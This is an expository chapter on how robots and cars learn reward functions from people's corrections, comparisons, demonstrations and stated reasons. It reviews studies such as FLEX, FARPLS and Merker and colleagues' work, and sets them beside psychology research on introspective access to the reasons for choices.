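A feature that begins as a sentence has a name from the start. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) introduces a method called FLEX that edits a robot's feature list in response to typed corrections. In the paper's example, a robot is carrying coffee and its user says, "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" GPT-4o then makes up to three edits:

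1. **Add.** If no feature on the list covers the complaint, the model names a new one (distance to the laptop) and writes code to compute it.
2. **Generalise.** It looks for the broader intention and widens the feature to match, here from the laptop to all electronic devices.
3. **Mask.** It goes through the list and removes features that seem irrelevant, such as the distance to a wooden bowl.

The robot then learns the weights from demonstrations. The researchers compared FLEX with methods that use GPT-4o in more limited or less structured ways, in seven navigation scenarios that each needed different edits. A score of 1 means that the robot behaved as well as possible, and 0 means as badly as possible. Three of the scenarios show the pattern:

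| Method | List lacks a feature | List lacks one feature and has an irrelevant one | List needs all three edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLEX | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Only adds features | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| Starts with a long list and only removes features | 0.95 | 0.43 | 0.83 |
| Asks GPT-4o for a whole new list at once | 0.64 | 0.99 | 0.78 |

FLEX also performed better than the other methods over a series of five corrections in simulated tasks with a robot arm. It learned the right reward after one or two corrections, while the other methods got worse as irrelevant features accumulated.

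Twelve people then typed corrections for the simulated arm. They rated FLEX significantly higher at understanding what they meant than both the method that only adds features and the one that only removes them. When the researchers combined these corrections with experts' demonstrations on a real arm, FLEX again learned the right reward by the end of the series.

These tests favoured a language model's common sense, because the researchers told people what to want, and most people share all of those preferences: keep coffee away from electronics, a lit candle away from paper, and a bowling ball away from glass. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* acknowledges that FLEX breaks down for personal or counterintuitive preferences. Suppose the wooden bowl is an heirloom, but its owner complains only about the laptop because the robot hasn't yet come near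 the bowl. GPT-4o may remove the bowl from the list, and the owner would find out when the robot spills coffee on it. Asking "Does the distance to the bowl matter to you?" before removing the feature would take a few seconds.

FLEX also uses corrections only to decide which features belong on the list. "Stay even further away from the laptop" means that an existing feature should count for more, but FLEX doesn't use that information and learns the feature's weight only from the demonstrations. If Ruth typed a complaint about hard braking, the car could add smoothness to the list, but it would still need comparisons or importance queries to learn that smoothness matters eight times as much to her as speed.

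## Telling people which feature to look at before they compare

An importance query relies on people to work out which feature drove their choice. The learner can instead find the feature its data give the least information about, name it, and ask for a comparison or demonstration that bears on it. For example, a car might tell Tom that it is unsure how much room to leave around cyclists, then show him two drives to compare. Tom knows which feature to look at and doesn't have to explain his choice.

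### What people miss when they compare

Answer models for comparisons usually assume that people take in every feature of both options. In *FARPLS*, Lyu, Bai and colleagues (2024) observed twelve people comparing 36 pairs of videos in which a robot arm moves a can from a table to a bin. The participants then watched recordings of their screens and described what they had been thinking.

Several participants had trouble deciding what to judge by. One first thought knocking a can over was a serious fault, because the robot might not be able to pick it up again. He changed his mind after seeing the robot push a can down and grab it anyway, so his early and late answers may have followed different standards. Others couldn't tell whether a path was long because they didn't know how long paths usually were. One participant called the work "incredibly tedious", and people overlooked details such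 as a can lightly hitting the table. The videos also couldn't show some features, such as how hard the gripper pressed.

Lyu and colleagues then built FARPLS, a labelling interface meant to help with these problems. Buttons under the videos jump to key moments, such as collisions. A chart shows each video's most unusual feature, the one that is the most standard deviations from its average across all the videos. The first pairs cover a wide range of behaviour so that people learn what is normal. Every ten pairs or so, the program repeats an earlier pair. It displays praise if the person gives the same answer again and a suggestion to take a break if they don't.

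In the evaluation, 21 people used FARPLS and 21 used a plain interface with two videos side by side. Each person judged 105 different pairs and 10 repeats.

| Measure | Plain interface | FARPLS | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated pairs answered the same way | 79% | 89% | Yes |
| Total labelling time | 1,350 s | 1,877 s | Yes |
| Support for identifying important features (1–7) | 4.10 | 5.76 | Yes |
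| Boredom (1–7) | 4.95 | 4.19 | Yes |
| Mental effort (1–7) | 3.28 | 3.00 | No |
| Confidence in the answers (1–7) | 4.81 | 5.29 | No |
| Sense of having overlooked details (1–7) | 4.00 | 3.90 | No |

The extra consistency roughly made up for the extra time. If people make random mistakes at the same rate on every pair, 79% agreement with the plain interface implies that 12% of answers are wrong, and 89% agreement with FARPLS implies 6%. An answer then carries at most 0.47 bits with the plain interface and 0.68 bits with FARPLS, about 44% more. Labelling took 39% longer with FARPLS, so people gave about the same amount of information per second.

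Consistent answers can still be inaccurate, because someone who always follows the highlighted feature will be very consistent even if they care more about something else. The charts also highlight features that are unusual in the whole collection, which may not differ between the two videos in a pair. Because FARPLS also changed the order of the pairs and gave people feedback, we can't attribute the improvement to the highlighting alone.

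The last row of the table may matter most. People with the plain interface had less help noticing details, but were no more likely to think they had missed any. If people can't tell what they have overlooked, the learner has to find it some other way.

### One feature at a time, in context

FARPLS draws attention to particular features but still asks for an overall judgement. In *Context Matters*, Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025) ask people to judge a single feature, and learn their overall preferences separately.

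Their method is for features whose importance depends on the situation. A robot's distance from a stove matters when the stove is hot and not when it is cold, although the person's wish for safety is the same in both cases. A fixed weight on distance can't represent this. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues therefore replace each feature $\phi_i$ with a calibrated feature $\phi'_i$, which is a small neural network. It takes the feature's value and the whole situation $s$, and returns a number between 0 and 1 for how well the robot respects that feature in that situation. The reward is

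$$R(s) = \sum_i \theta_i\, \phi'_i\big(\phi_i(s),\, s\big).$$

When the stove is cold, $\phi'$ should be the same at every distance, so distance doesn't affect the reward. When the stove is hot, $\phi'$ should rise as the robot moves away.

To train the network, the robot shows the person two situations and asks in which one it keeps a better distance from the stove, given the context. The person picks one or answers that they are equal, which the feature questions of Peng and colleagues didn't allow. The answers are used to train $\phi'_i$ with the Bradley-Terry formula, with the calibrated feature in place of the reward. "Equal" answers get ten times the weight of the others because they show where a feature stops mattering.

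A question that names the feature to look at concerns only that feature, as a feature preference does, but it can compare being 20 cm from a warm stove with being 50 cm from a hot one. The answer doesn't show how the person weighs stove distance against other features. The learner estimates those weights afterwards from ordinary comparisons.

Forsey-Smerek and colleagues tested this with simulated people and a robot arm carrying a block, a cup or a utensil. They compared it with neural networks that had learned a shared representation from overall comparisons made under 1 to 50 different rewards. After five comparisons about a new reward, the calibrated features predicted 75% to 86% of preferences correctly, depending on the task, which was 4 to 15 percentage points better than the best competing network. The advantage was 4 to 9 points when context affected all three features in a task.

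They also report that their method needed a tenth as many preference queries to reach the same accuracy. This figure excludes the earlier training, in which every method used 100 answers, or 300 when context affected all three features. If 10 comparisons can replace 100 after those 300 answers, the total for one reward falls from 400 to 310. The saving grows when people reuse the features, so teaching ten different rewards would take 400 answers instead of 1,300.

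Twelve people then taught a simulated robot how utensil sharpness should affect its distance from a person, and how stove heat should affect its distance from the stove. They answered 100 questions about each, which the researchers expected to take eight to ten minutes. Afterwards they inspected four versions of the feature, without knowing which was which, and rated how well each captured their wishes on a scale from 4 to 28. The average rating was 12.3 for the original feature, 19.4 after 25 answers, 22.3 after 50 and 22.7 after 100. About 50 answers per feature therefore seem to be enough.

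The participants wanted different things from the robot. Seven of the twelve wanted it to keep further from a hotter stove. One wanted the same distance at any heat, and another wanted an exception for when the robot was holding a spatula. A general model of what people want would have missed these differences. However, the participants taught only the individual features, so the study doesn't show whether the final reward would have matched their overall preferences.

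### Finding the feature that demonstrations neglected

Forsey-Smerek and colleagues decided in advance which features to ask about. When the list of features is longer, a learner needs a way to find the underspecified ones, which matter to the person but which it has little data about so far. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (May 2026) presents a method that searches for them in the person's demonstrations.

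The usual model of a demonstrator has one rationality coefficient. Here every feature has its own, so the probability of demonstrating trajectory $\xi$ is

$$P(\xi \mid \theta, \beta) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_i \beta_i\,\theta_i\,\Phi_i(\xi)\Big).$$

The per-feature rationality vector lists the coefficients $\beta_i$, which describe how carefully the person attended to each feature. If someone carrying a mug across a table watches its tilt and forgets about the laptop, the coefficient is high for tilt and close to zero for laptop distance. If the latter were exactly zero, the weight on laptop distance would not affect the demonstrations.

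A feature that someone controls carefully should have similar values in every demonstration, while a neglected one should vary. The robot uses this to find the neglected features:

1. A language model, GPT-5.2, removes features that a typical person wouldn't consider necessary for the task.
2. The robot computes the variance of each remaining feature across the demonstrations.
3. It compares each variance with two reference distributions, one from simulated demonstrators who pursue the feature and one from simulated demonstrators who ignore it.
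4. It calculates the probability of every possible set of neglected features and picks the most probable set.

For example, if a person is initially judged equally likely to ignore the laptop or avoid it, and the observed variance in laptop distance is ten times as likely if they ignore it as if they avoid it, the probability that they ignored it is 10/11, or about 0.91.

Variance can't show why someone neglected a feature, so the method relies on the language model to separate what people forgot from what they don't care about. The model is instructed to treat a feature as irrelevant if its importance is unclear, so an unusual preference, such as keeping coffee away from an heirloom bowl, would probably never come up. The paper suggests the robot could first ask the general relevance question, which is whether a feature matters. The method can also miss a feature that barely changed during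 teaching. If the laptop always stood in a far corner, its distance might vary little whether or not the person paid attention to it.

Once the robot has found a neglected feature, it names the feature, for example by saying "I am uncertain how to handle distance to the laptop", and asks for demonstrations that focus on it. When learning from these new demonstrations, the robot assumes a high coefficient for the named feature and low ones for the rest. It does the reverse for the original demonstrations. Each set therefore mainly affects the weights of the features that people were attending to when they gave it.

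In simulation, a robot arm carried coffee past a laptop and a person. It started with ten demonstrations that neglected one or two of four features, then received up to five more. The robot generally recovered the reward faster by asking about the features the method had found than by asking about random ones, including when the list contained four irrelevant objects. The benefit was small when the neglected feature was height above the table, because demonstrations that did well on the other three features often did well on height too.

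Twelve people then guided a real robot arm by hand. Each gave three demonstrations for each of two neglected features under three conditions. Reward in the table is the true reward of the trajectories that the learned reward ranks highest, as a fraction of the range between the worst and best available trajectories.

| What the robot did before asking for demonstrations | Change in reward | Workload (0–100) | Preferred by |
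|---|---|---|---|
| Gave no guidance | −0.018 | 28.1 | 2 people |
| Showed how it would do the task | −0.016 | 28.3 | 5 people |
| Named the neglected feature | +0.021 | 25.6 | 5 people |

The difference in reward was statistically significant, but the gain was only about 2% of the range. The gain also depended on how the robot interpreted the demonstrations. The robot used the special coefficients only when it had named the feature. Without those coefficients, the same demonstrations changed the reward by −0.017, no better than in the other conditions. When the robot used the coefficients in all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant.

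Naming the feature may therefore help mainly by telling the robot which feature a demonstration is meant to teach. That is useful because a robot that hasn't directed someone's attention has no good reason to assume which feature they were focusing on. People who were asked to focus on a feature reported doing so, and they controlled the others less carefully. When people instead had to diagnose the problem by watching the robot, they often picked the wrong feature.

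The wording also caused confusion because it named a feature without making clear what the robot needed to learn about it. Some people took uncertainty about the laptop as a request to show a safe working distance, so they moved fairly close to it. Others stayed as far away as they could. In the laptop task, people's average distance from the laptop varied more with the explanation (standard deviation 0.137) than without guidance (0.062).

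### Using comparisons to fill the gaps

Comparisons avoid this confusion because the robot provides both behaviours. In their October 2026 paper, the same three researchers, Merker and colleagues, again start from demonstrations that neglect some features, but use comparisons to supply the missing information.

The learner's belief after the demonstrations may be wrong as well as incomplete. Suppose Tom neglected clearance when he showed the car how to drive, and the car now assigns a probability of 0.95 to Nora's weights and 0.05 to his. It asks Tom whether to overtake, which would gain a unit of speed and lose a unit of clearance. With $\beta = 1$, four correct answers raise the probability of his weights only to 0.56. If the car had started with both sets of weights equally likely, the same four answers would have raised it to 0.96. The car is also less likely to ask this question, because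 its mistaken belief lowers the expected information from the answer from 0.11 bits to 0.02.

Merker and colleagues' solution is to correct the belief before asking anything. They summarise what the demonstrations suggest about the weights as a Gaussian, or bell-shaped, distribution, and then edit it separately for three groups of features:

| Group of features | Starting estimate of the weight | Confidence in that estimate |
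|---|---|---|
| Well covered by the demonstrations | Taken from the demonstrations | Taken from the demonstrations |
| Underspecified | Zero | None, so every weight is equally plausible |
| Probably irrelevant | Zero | Higher the more often a language model calls the feature irrelevant |

They call the result an informed prior. The learner then picks comparisons by information gain. Most of its uncertainty is now about the underspecified features, so it tends to choose pairs that differ on them, even without a special rule for doing so.

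The robot can also tell people which features to look at. When it does, it uses the attention model from the section on answer models, with a positive coefficient for the underspecified features and zero for all others. Without an explanation, it assumes people attend to all features equally.

In simulation, the informed prior improved behaviour over the standard method by 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten, averaged over 20 combinations of tasks and features neglected in the demonstrations. The largest gain, 30.8%, came after four questions in a task where the robot carried a sharp utensil and the neglected features were the distance to a person and whether the utensil pointed at them.

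Two ablations help to explain the gain. Summarising the belief as a Gaussian without editing it did worse than the standard method, so the summary itself doesn't help. Correcting only the irrelevant features beat the standard method but did worse than the full informed prior. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from discarding wrong inferences from the demonstrations about the neglected features.

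Merker and colleagues also ran the learned behaviour on a real robot arm carrying a knife through a kitchen with a cat on the counter. When the demonstrations did not account for the cat, the standard method still brought the knife much closer to it after ten questions than the informed prior did. The two methods behaved alike when the demonstrations did not account for where the knife pointed, partly because the knife's direction varied so much across the available trajectories that useful comparisons were easy to find.

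### Testing the prior and the explanation separately

Twelve people answered comparison questions about a simulated arm carrying coffee. Each participant tried both kinds of prior, each with and without an explanation. In each of these four conditions, they answered ten questions about a task whose demonstrations had neglected the laptop and ten about a task whose demonstrations had neglected the person. When there was an explanation, participants were told which feature had been neglected and asked to focus on it.

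| Effect on the learned reward after ten questions | F(1, 11) | p |
|---|---|---|
| Informed prior | 126.68 | < .001 |
| Explanation | 71.92 | < .001 |
| Interaction of the two | 15.33 | .002 |

Used alone, the informed prior and the explanation improved the reward by about the same amount. The positive interaction means that they helped more together than their separate effects would predict. Unlike the driving study by Basu and colleagues, this design separates the effect of choosing better pairs from the effect of what people do when they answer.

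Explanations also made the questions easier to answer and their purpose clearer. On the 0–100 workload scale, the explanation lowered the average from 24.7 to 17.6 without the informed prior, and from 25.1 to 17.2 with it. In the earlier study, the average workload was 24.2 when people guided the arm by hand after an explanation. That is higher than for comparisons with an explanation, but the difference between the two groups of 12 people wasn't significant. Only the physical effort was clearly lower with comparisons.

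The task was easier in the study than it would be in a home because the researchers told participants to keep the mug upright, close to the table, and away from the laptop and the person. If the robot then asks them to focus on the laptop, they only have to see which path stays further from it. People working out their own preferences would also have to decide whether they care about the laptop at all.

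The researchers also supplied the correct grouping of features, so the robot never named the wrong feature. In the simulations, where it had to work out the groups itself, it sometimes treated a well-covered feature as underspecified. It then discarded a good estimate and performed worse until new answers replaced the lost information. Overlooking a neglected feature could do more harm, because the robot would keep its wrong estimate and direct people's attention to other features.

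Every participant began each task with the same demonstrations, which came from a simulated person. The large F values show that the effects were consistent across people, but the study tested only two starting beliefs, one for each task.

### What a focused answer leaves out

Asking people to focus on one feature turns a comparison into something close to a feature preference. When asked to focus on clearance, Nora and Tom both prefer the wider of two gaps, so the learner's only evidence of how much each values clearance is how often they make mistakes.

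If Nora looks only at the gap, she may well make no mistakes. After she chooses a gap of 2 m over one of 1 m ten times in a row, a learner that assumes $\beta = 1$ and initially gave Nora's and Tom's weights equal probability gives Tom's weights a probability of 0.95. The car would then stay behind slow traffic when she wants it to overtake, even though she followed the instructions and answered every question correctly.

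A similar problem appeared in Merker and colleagues' simulations. When the demonstrations had neglected one feature, performance with explanations improved quickly, peaked after a few questions and then declined. The learner limits the weight vector to a length of 1, so as the weight on the named feature grows, the others have to shrink. If it rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the maximum combined length of the other weights falls from 0.87 to 0.44. The answers can't prevent this shrinking because they contain no information about the right balance. With two neglected features, explanations made little difference, perhaps because people still had to weigh the two named features against each other.

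In the simulations, explanations with the standard prior eventually did worse than no explanations, but they helped real people over ten questions. This is probably because the simulated people already attend to every feature, so directing their attention only removes information. Real people overlook things, as they did in Lyu and colleagues' interviews, so an explanation can also make their answers more reliable.

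Some participants noticed the missing trade-offs. One wasn't "sure how much to prioritize" the named feature over the others, and another "liked balancing" the features without guidance. Others found it easier to teach the robot when they knew what it was unsure about. Participants ranked the two conditions with explanations slightly higher than the two without, but the differences weren't significant.

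Merker and colleagues suggest directing people's attention to more features as the neglected ones become clearer, but haven't tested when to do this or whether changing the instructions would confuse people. The robot could also name the uncertain feature together with one it already understands, and show a pair that trades one off against the other. At $\beta = 1$, asking about clearance alone gives 0.03 bits of information about whether the passenger is Nora or Tom, while asking the passenger to weigh clearance against speed in the overtaking example gives 0.11 bits. Nora and Tom would also give different answers, so Nora's consistency would no longer count as evidence for Tom's weights.

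## Whether people can say which features drive their choices

Telling people which feature is uncertain, as in Merker and colleagues' study, only directs their attention to it. An importance query requires more of them, because Nora has to know why she made her choice. The answer model assumes that people usually name the feature that contributed most, and that their mistakes are random. Psychologists have debated the first assumption since the 1970s, but the second matters even more for learning the reward function.

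### Reasons that sound plausible

Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argue in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements. When asked for a reason, people work out what would plausibly lead to such a choice and report that, although it feels to them like looking inward.

In one of their studies, 52 shoppers compared four pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the rightmost almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked. In another study, 81 students memorised word pairs such as "ocean-moon" and later named a detergent. Memorising the word pairs doubled how often students gave target words such as "Tide", from 10% to 20% on average. The students remembered the pairs but almost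 never mentioned them when explaining their answers, and gave reasons like "Tide is the best-known detergent".

People also credit things that had no effect. Nisbett and Wilson had 152 students read a scene from a novel, with or without a passage about a baby's messy crib. The passage made no detectable difference to the scene's emotional impact, but 86% of those who read it said it had increased the impact.

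Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues found a more striking failure in 2005, which they call choice blindness. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which was more attractive. On some trials they secretly swapped the photographs, handed people the face they had rejected, and asked why they had chosen it. People noticed at most about a quarter of the swaps. When they missed a swap, they explained a choice they hadn't made, sometimes by pointing to a detail that only the rejected face had.

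Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment by Nisbett and Nancy Bellows that is closer to an importance query because it covers several factors at once. People read a job applicant's folder and judged her on four qualities. The researchers varied five factors, such as whether she was attractive, had excellent grades or had spilled coffee during the interview. The readers then reported how each factor had affected each judgement. Observers who hadn't read the folder predicted how such factors would affect someone's judgement.

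| Judgement | Correlation of readers' reports with actual effects | Correlation of readers' reports with observers' predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |
| Sympathy towards clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |

The readers were accurate only about intelligence, where everyone knows what ought to count. The observers were just as accurate on intelligence (0.98). Nisbett and Wilson conclude that both groups applied the same common theories about what influences people.

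If that were also true of passengers, importance queries would be nearly useless. Nora and Tom would both name whatever people generally consider a good reason to prefer a drive. Their answers would be equally likely under either set of weights, so they would provide no information about which passenger is in the car.

Nisbett and Wilson expect people to report the cause of a choice accurately when the real cause comes to mind easily, is plausible, and has few plausible alternatives. Speed and clearance meet the first two conditions. The third is harder to meet, because a list of seven driving features includes six other possible answers, most of them plausible. Nisbett and Wilson also expect reports to become less accurate with time, which is a reason to ask right after the choice.

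### What the critics dispute

Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge several weaknesses. They picked situations where they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions of what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports. Shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. And a factor can affect a choice without being its main cause. If 20% of students say "Tide" after learning the word pairs and 10% would have said it anyway, the word pairs explain only about half of those answers.

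Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller replied in 1978 that the argument was hard to falsify and that some of the statistical tests were inappropriate. They reanalysed the Nisbett and Bellows experiment and found evidence that people did have access to their reasons. There are at least two reasons to doubt the original analysis. Each correlation covers only five factors, so a measured value of 0.14 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.85 to 0.91. The analysis also compares averages, so if attractiveness makes one reader like the applicant more and another like her less, the average effect can be zero even though both readers report their own reactions correctly.

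*Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) argues that Nisbett and Wilson reviewed earlier research selectively, and that their data don't hold up after accounting for demand characteristics, the cues that suggest to participants what an experimenter expects. It also objects to using the similarity between participants' and observers' answers as evidence, which seems right, since an observer can correctly guess what a participant knows directly.

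In *Self-reports on mental processes*, Nihm criticises experiments that deceive people and show different versions to different groups. Someone who reads a scene with the crib passage has never read it without the passage, so only the experimenter can compare the two versions to see how the passage changed the scene's impact. People who fail to identify the manipulated factor then appear not to understand themselves. Importance queries avoid this problem because the passenger sees both drives.

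### Stated weights against fitted weights

Another way to test self-knowledge is to estimate from a person's judgements how much weight they give each feature, then compare those weights with the ones the person states. Nisbett and Wilson discuss a 1971 review of such studies by Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein. Most participants were clinical psychologists diagnosing patients from test scores or stockbrokers judging shares from figures such as earnings. Slovic and Lichtenstein concluded that self-insight was poor, because in every study that allowed the comparison, the stated weights differed seriously from the estimated ones.

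Nisbett and Wilson were struck instead that almost all the studies found some agreement. They attributed it to training, since these professionals had learned explicit rules about how much each factor should count. To test this, they suggested asking what weights a colleague would use. If those answers predict the person's judgements equally well, the person's own report need not have come from introspection.

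A discrepancy can also come from the fitted weights. When two features always change together, as speed and clearance do in the first Nora and Tom example, many sets of weights fit the judgements equally well. A statistical method may then produce a set that doesn't match an accurate report.

The strongest recent evidence supports the view that people know which features drive their choices. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) criticise the research of the 1970s and 1980s for assuming that everyone adds up weighted attributes. In their data, only 40% of people did. The others used shortcuts, such as choosing by a single attribute. An accurate report can look inaccurate if a researcher fits the wrong kind of model.

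Morris and colleagues had each participant make 100 choices between two options with nine attributes each. In two studies the options were homes to rent. In a third they were films, and participants had to watch the trailer of a film they had chosen. Afterwards, participants reported how much weight they had given each attribute and which shortcuts they had used. The researchers compared these reports with the weights and the method that best explained the choices. Each study's analysis included between 235 and 251 people.

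| | Homes, same pairs for everyone | Homes, different pairs for each person | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average correlation between stated and fitted weights | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| Same, without people who used only one attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| People who reported exactly the right method (chance: 17%) | 35% | 36% | 47% |

About half the people in the studies of homes used a single attribute, so they only had to name it. That inflates the figures in the first row, but the second row shows that the others did well too. People also knew more than which attributes they had ignored, because the results hold up when the analysis includes only each person's three most heavily weighted attributes, with correlations of 0.71, 0.80 and 0.42.

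Morris and colleagues also ran the comparison with observers. Each observer saw all the choices of one participant and earned a bonus for guessing that person's weights accurately. The participants had no such bonus, but their reports were more accurate. The observers' average correlation was 0.17 lower for homes and 0.25 lower for films. This is hard to explain if people only apply common theories or infer their reasons from their own choices, because the observers could use the same theories and choices.

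The result surprised specialists. The researchers described the study of homes to 147 people who work on decision-making and asked them to predict the average correlation. The mean prediction was 0.44, and only three people predicted at least 0.80.

These figures may not apply directly to a passenger in a car. The researchers told participants at the start to pay attention to how they chose. Participants saw each option as a set of attributes, whereas a passenger first has to notice details such as how close the car came to a cyclist. Participants also reported their weights over 100 choices, not the reason for one choice. Someone can know that they generally care about safety and still be wrong about why they preferred one drive to another.

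Accuracy also varied widely, from perfect to worse than chance. Morris and colleagues looked for traits that would predict it, including reasoning ability, attention and people's own ratings of their insight into themselves, but none did so reliably. A learner therefore can't tell whose reasons to trust by asking people how well they know themselves.

### Ranges and splits

Decision analysts have studied a different kind of error. They help people choose between options such as jobs or building sites by asking how much each attribute matters. As explained earlier, the right answer depends on each attribute's range.

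Rüdiger von Nitzsch and Martin Weber reported in 1993 that when they changed an attribute's range, people adjusted their importance ratings too little. Gregory Fischer found in 1995 that the size of this error depends on the type of question. Direct ratings of importance were the least sensitive to the range. Swing weights, for which people judge how valuable it is to move an attribute from its worst level to its best, were more sensitive, and questions that made people trade one attribute against another were the most sensitive.

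This matters for importance queries even though each pair supplies its own range. Suppose the passenger with weights of 0.6 on speed and 0.4 on clearance compares two drives on a congested street, which differ by 0.1 units in speed and 2 units in clearance. Speed contributes 0.06 to her preference and clearance contributes 0.8, so she should say "clearance". If she names the feature that usually matters more to her, she will say "speed". With a feature coefficient of 2.5, that answer multiplies the odds in favour of Nora's weights (0.9 on speed, 0.1 on clearance) over her own by 2.6. After five such answers, a learner that started with both sets of weights equally likely would assign Nora's a probability of 0.99.

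The weights people give also depend on how a designer divides up the list. Martin Weber, Franz Eisenführ and Detlof von Winterfeldt found in 1988 that splitting an attribute into more detailed parts raises its total weight. If a designer splits "clearance" into "distance to cars", "distance to cyclists" and "distance to pedestrians", we expect people to give the three together more weight than they gave clearance alone.

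An importance query can produce the opposite effect, because the answer names only the feature with the largest contribution. Suppose clearance contributes 0.8 to a choice and speed contributes 0.5, so the correct answer is "clearance". If the designer splits clearance into two features that contribute 0.4 each, the correct answer becomes "speed". A learner that uses the same feature list can account for this, since its answer model includes the split contributions. But a person who still thinks of clearance as one thing will name one of its parts, and the learner will then overestimate that part.

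### When stated importance works as well

Market researchers face the same question in practice. In conjoint analysis, they ask people to rate or choose between whole products, then use a statistical model to estimate how much each attribute matters. In the self-explicated approach, they ask people directly how desirable each level of an attribute is and how important the attribute is to them. Given the evidence on ranges, we might expect conjoint analysis to work much better.

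Conjoint analysis, which infers how much each attribute matters from people's judgments of whole products, often doesn't predict choices better than asking people directly. In 1997, V. Srinivasan and Chan Su Park tested a hybrid method that used direct questions to find each person's most important attributes, ran a conjoint analysis on those, and then combined the results. To their surprise, the direct questions alone predicted choices slightly better than the hybrid, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. In 2011, Oded Netzer and Srinivasan improved the direct questions by having people divide points between two attributes at a time, with a program choosing which two. This predicted choices better than the older direct method and the adaptive conjoint methods they tested.

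However, inaccurate weights can still predict choices well. If product A is better than B on every attribute that differs, any positive weights predict the right choice. A reward learner needs accurate weights for decisions that involve trade-offs, such as whether to overtake.

Still, these results rule out the most pessimistic reading of Nisbett and Wilson, that people's statements about importance reflect only what everyone believes. Such statements could hardly compete with a model fitted to each person's own judgements. The success of Netzer and Srinivasan's method also suggests that people answer better when asked about two attributes at a time than about a long list. A car could do the same by offering only two features.

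### The same wrong reason every time

A learner can tolerate a lot of random error in people's reasons. If Tom makes mistakes at the rate built into the model, then at a feature coefficient of 2.5 he says "clearance" more than seven times as often as "speed", so the correct answers soon outweigh the misleading ones.

Now suppose that Tom chooses by clearance but always says "speed". The learner shows him drive A, which is one unit faster, and drive B, which keeps one unit more clearance. He picks B and says "speed". The choice and the reason change the odds between his weights and Nora's as follows:

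$$\frac{P(\text{“speed”} \mid \text{Nora})}{P(\text{“speed”} \mid \text{Tom})} = e^{2.5\,(0.9 - 0.1)} \approx 7.4, \qquad \frac{P(\text{“B”} \mid \text{Tom})}{P(\text{“B”} \mid \text{Nora})} = e^{0.8\,\beta^c}.$$

The reason shifts the odds by a factor of 7.4 towards Nora's weights, which are wrong. The comparison coefficient $\beta^c$ determines how far the choice shifts them back. The table uses the two values of $\beta^c$ from the 2018 pilot and starts with Nora's and Tom's weights equally likely.

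| $\beta^c$ | Shift towards Tom from the choice | Belief in Tom after the choice alone | Belief in Tom after the choice and the reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 3.6 | 0.78 | 0.33 |
| 5.65 | 92 | 0.99 | 0.93 |

In both rows, the learner would have done better not to ask for a reason. At 1.6, it ends up believing the wrong weights, and more questions make this worse. After five identical answers, its belief in Tom is 0.03, whereas the five choices alone would have raised it to 0.998.

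The table overstates how much the comparison helps the learner, because it assumes that Tom always picks the right drive. If he makes as many mistakes as the coefficient implies, his choices outweigh the false reasons in the long run only when $\beta^c$ is above about 3. At $\beta^c = 1.6$, the learner moves towards the wrong weights on average even if Tom gives the false reason, "speed", only some of the time, as long as he gives it more than about 68% of the time and says "clearance" otherwise.

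A choice can offset a false reason more easily when the two features favour different drives. If drive A is better on both, Tom and Nora are equally likely to choose it, so the choice does nothing to offset it.

Even with very reliable comparisons, the learner can infer the wrong weights if another candidate explains both answers. Suppose the candidates also include the passenger who dislikes speed, with weights (−0.9, 0.1), and all three start equally likely. She would choose the slower drive B and truthfully say "speed". At $\beta^c = 5.65$, Tom's two answers give her weights a probability of 0.87 and his own only 0.12. The car would then drive slowly on an empty road, although Tom slightly prefers to go faster.

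The figures are the same for a person who chooses by speed but always says "clearance". This error may be the more common one, because safety is a more respectable reason than speed, and Nisbett and Wilson's account predicts that people tend to give reasons their culture supplies.

### Few reward learners test this

In many reward-learning experiments, the researchers told participants what to prefer. The study by Tung and colleagues, the 2026 study of explanations by Merker and colleagues, and *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* all used this design. Such experiments test how well people apply a given reward, so they don't measure how well people know the reasons for their own choices.

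Basu and colleagues let ten people express their own driving preferences, and most preferred the drives learned with reasons. We would expect a worse result if people's reasons had been badly and consistently wrong, unless the comparisons made up for them. Hirota and colleagues' participants also expressed their own opinions, but about what the robot should change. A person can know that a robot should slow down without knowing why they preferred one video to another.

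The closest thing to a direct test is the pilot in which Basu and colleagues fitted $\beta^f = 3.8$ to the features people named. If two drives differ by one unit on speed and clearance, this value implies that a passenger with Nora's weights, choosing from seven features, would name the feature with the larger contribution about 83% of the time. That is encouraging, but the paper doesn't explain how the researchers estimated each person's weights. If they used answers to rich queries, some of the agreement comes from fitting the weights to the features people named.

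A single coefficient also can't show what kind of mistakes people made. Someone who names a random feature on a fifth of the pairs and someone who says "safety" whenever speed was the real reason could get similar coefficients. The simulations by Basu and colleagues don't cover the second kind of mistake, because the simulated passengers never favoured a particular wrong feature.

A better test would combine the designs. Participants would choose between drives by their own preferences and name a feature each time, and many of the pairs would trade one feature against another. The researchers would fit weights to the choices alone and count how often the named feature had the largest fitted contribution. Observers would see the same pairs and choices and name features too. Comparing their accuracy with the participants' would show how much of the participants' accuracy came from self-knowledge.

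### Protecting the learner from false reasons

The simplest protection is to ask about a specific pair straight after the choice, as Basu and colleagues do. Fischer's results support asking questions that make the trade-off explicit, but no reward-learning study has compared people's reasons for choosing within a specific pair with the same people's general statements of importance. The learner should also randomise which of the two drives appears on each side. A habit of choosing the right-hand option, like that of the stocking shoppers, then adds random error instead of favouring particular features.

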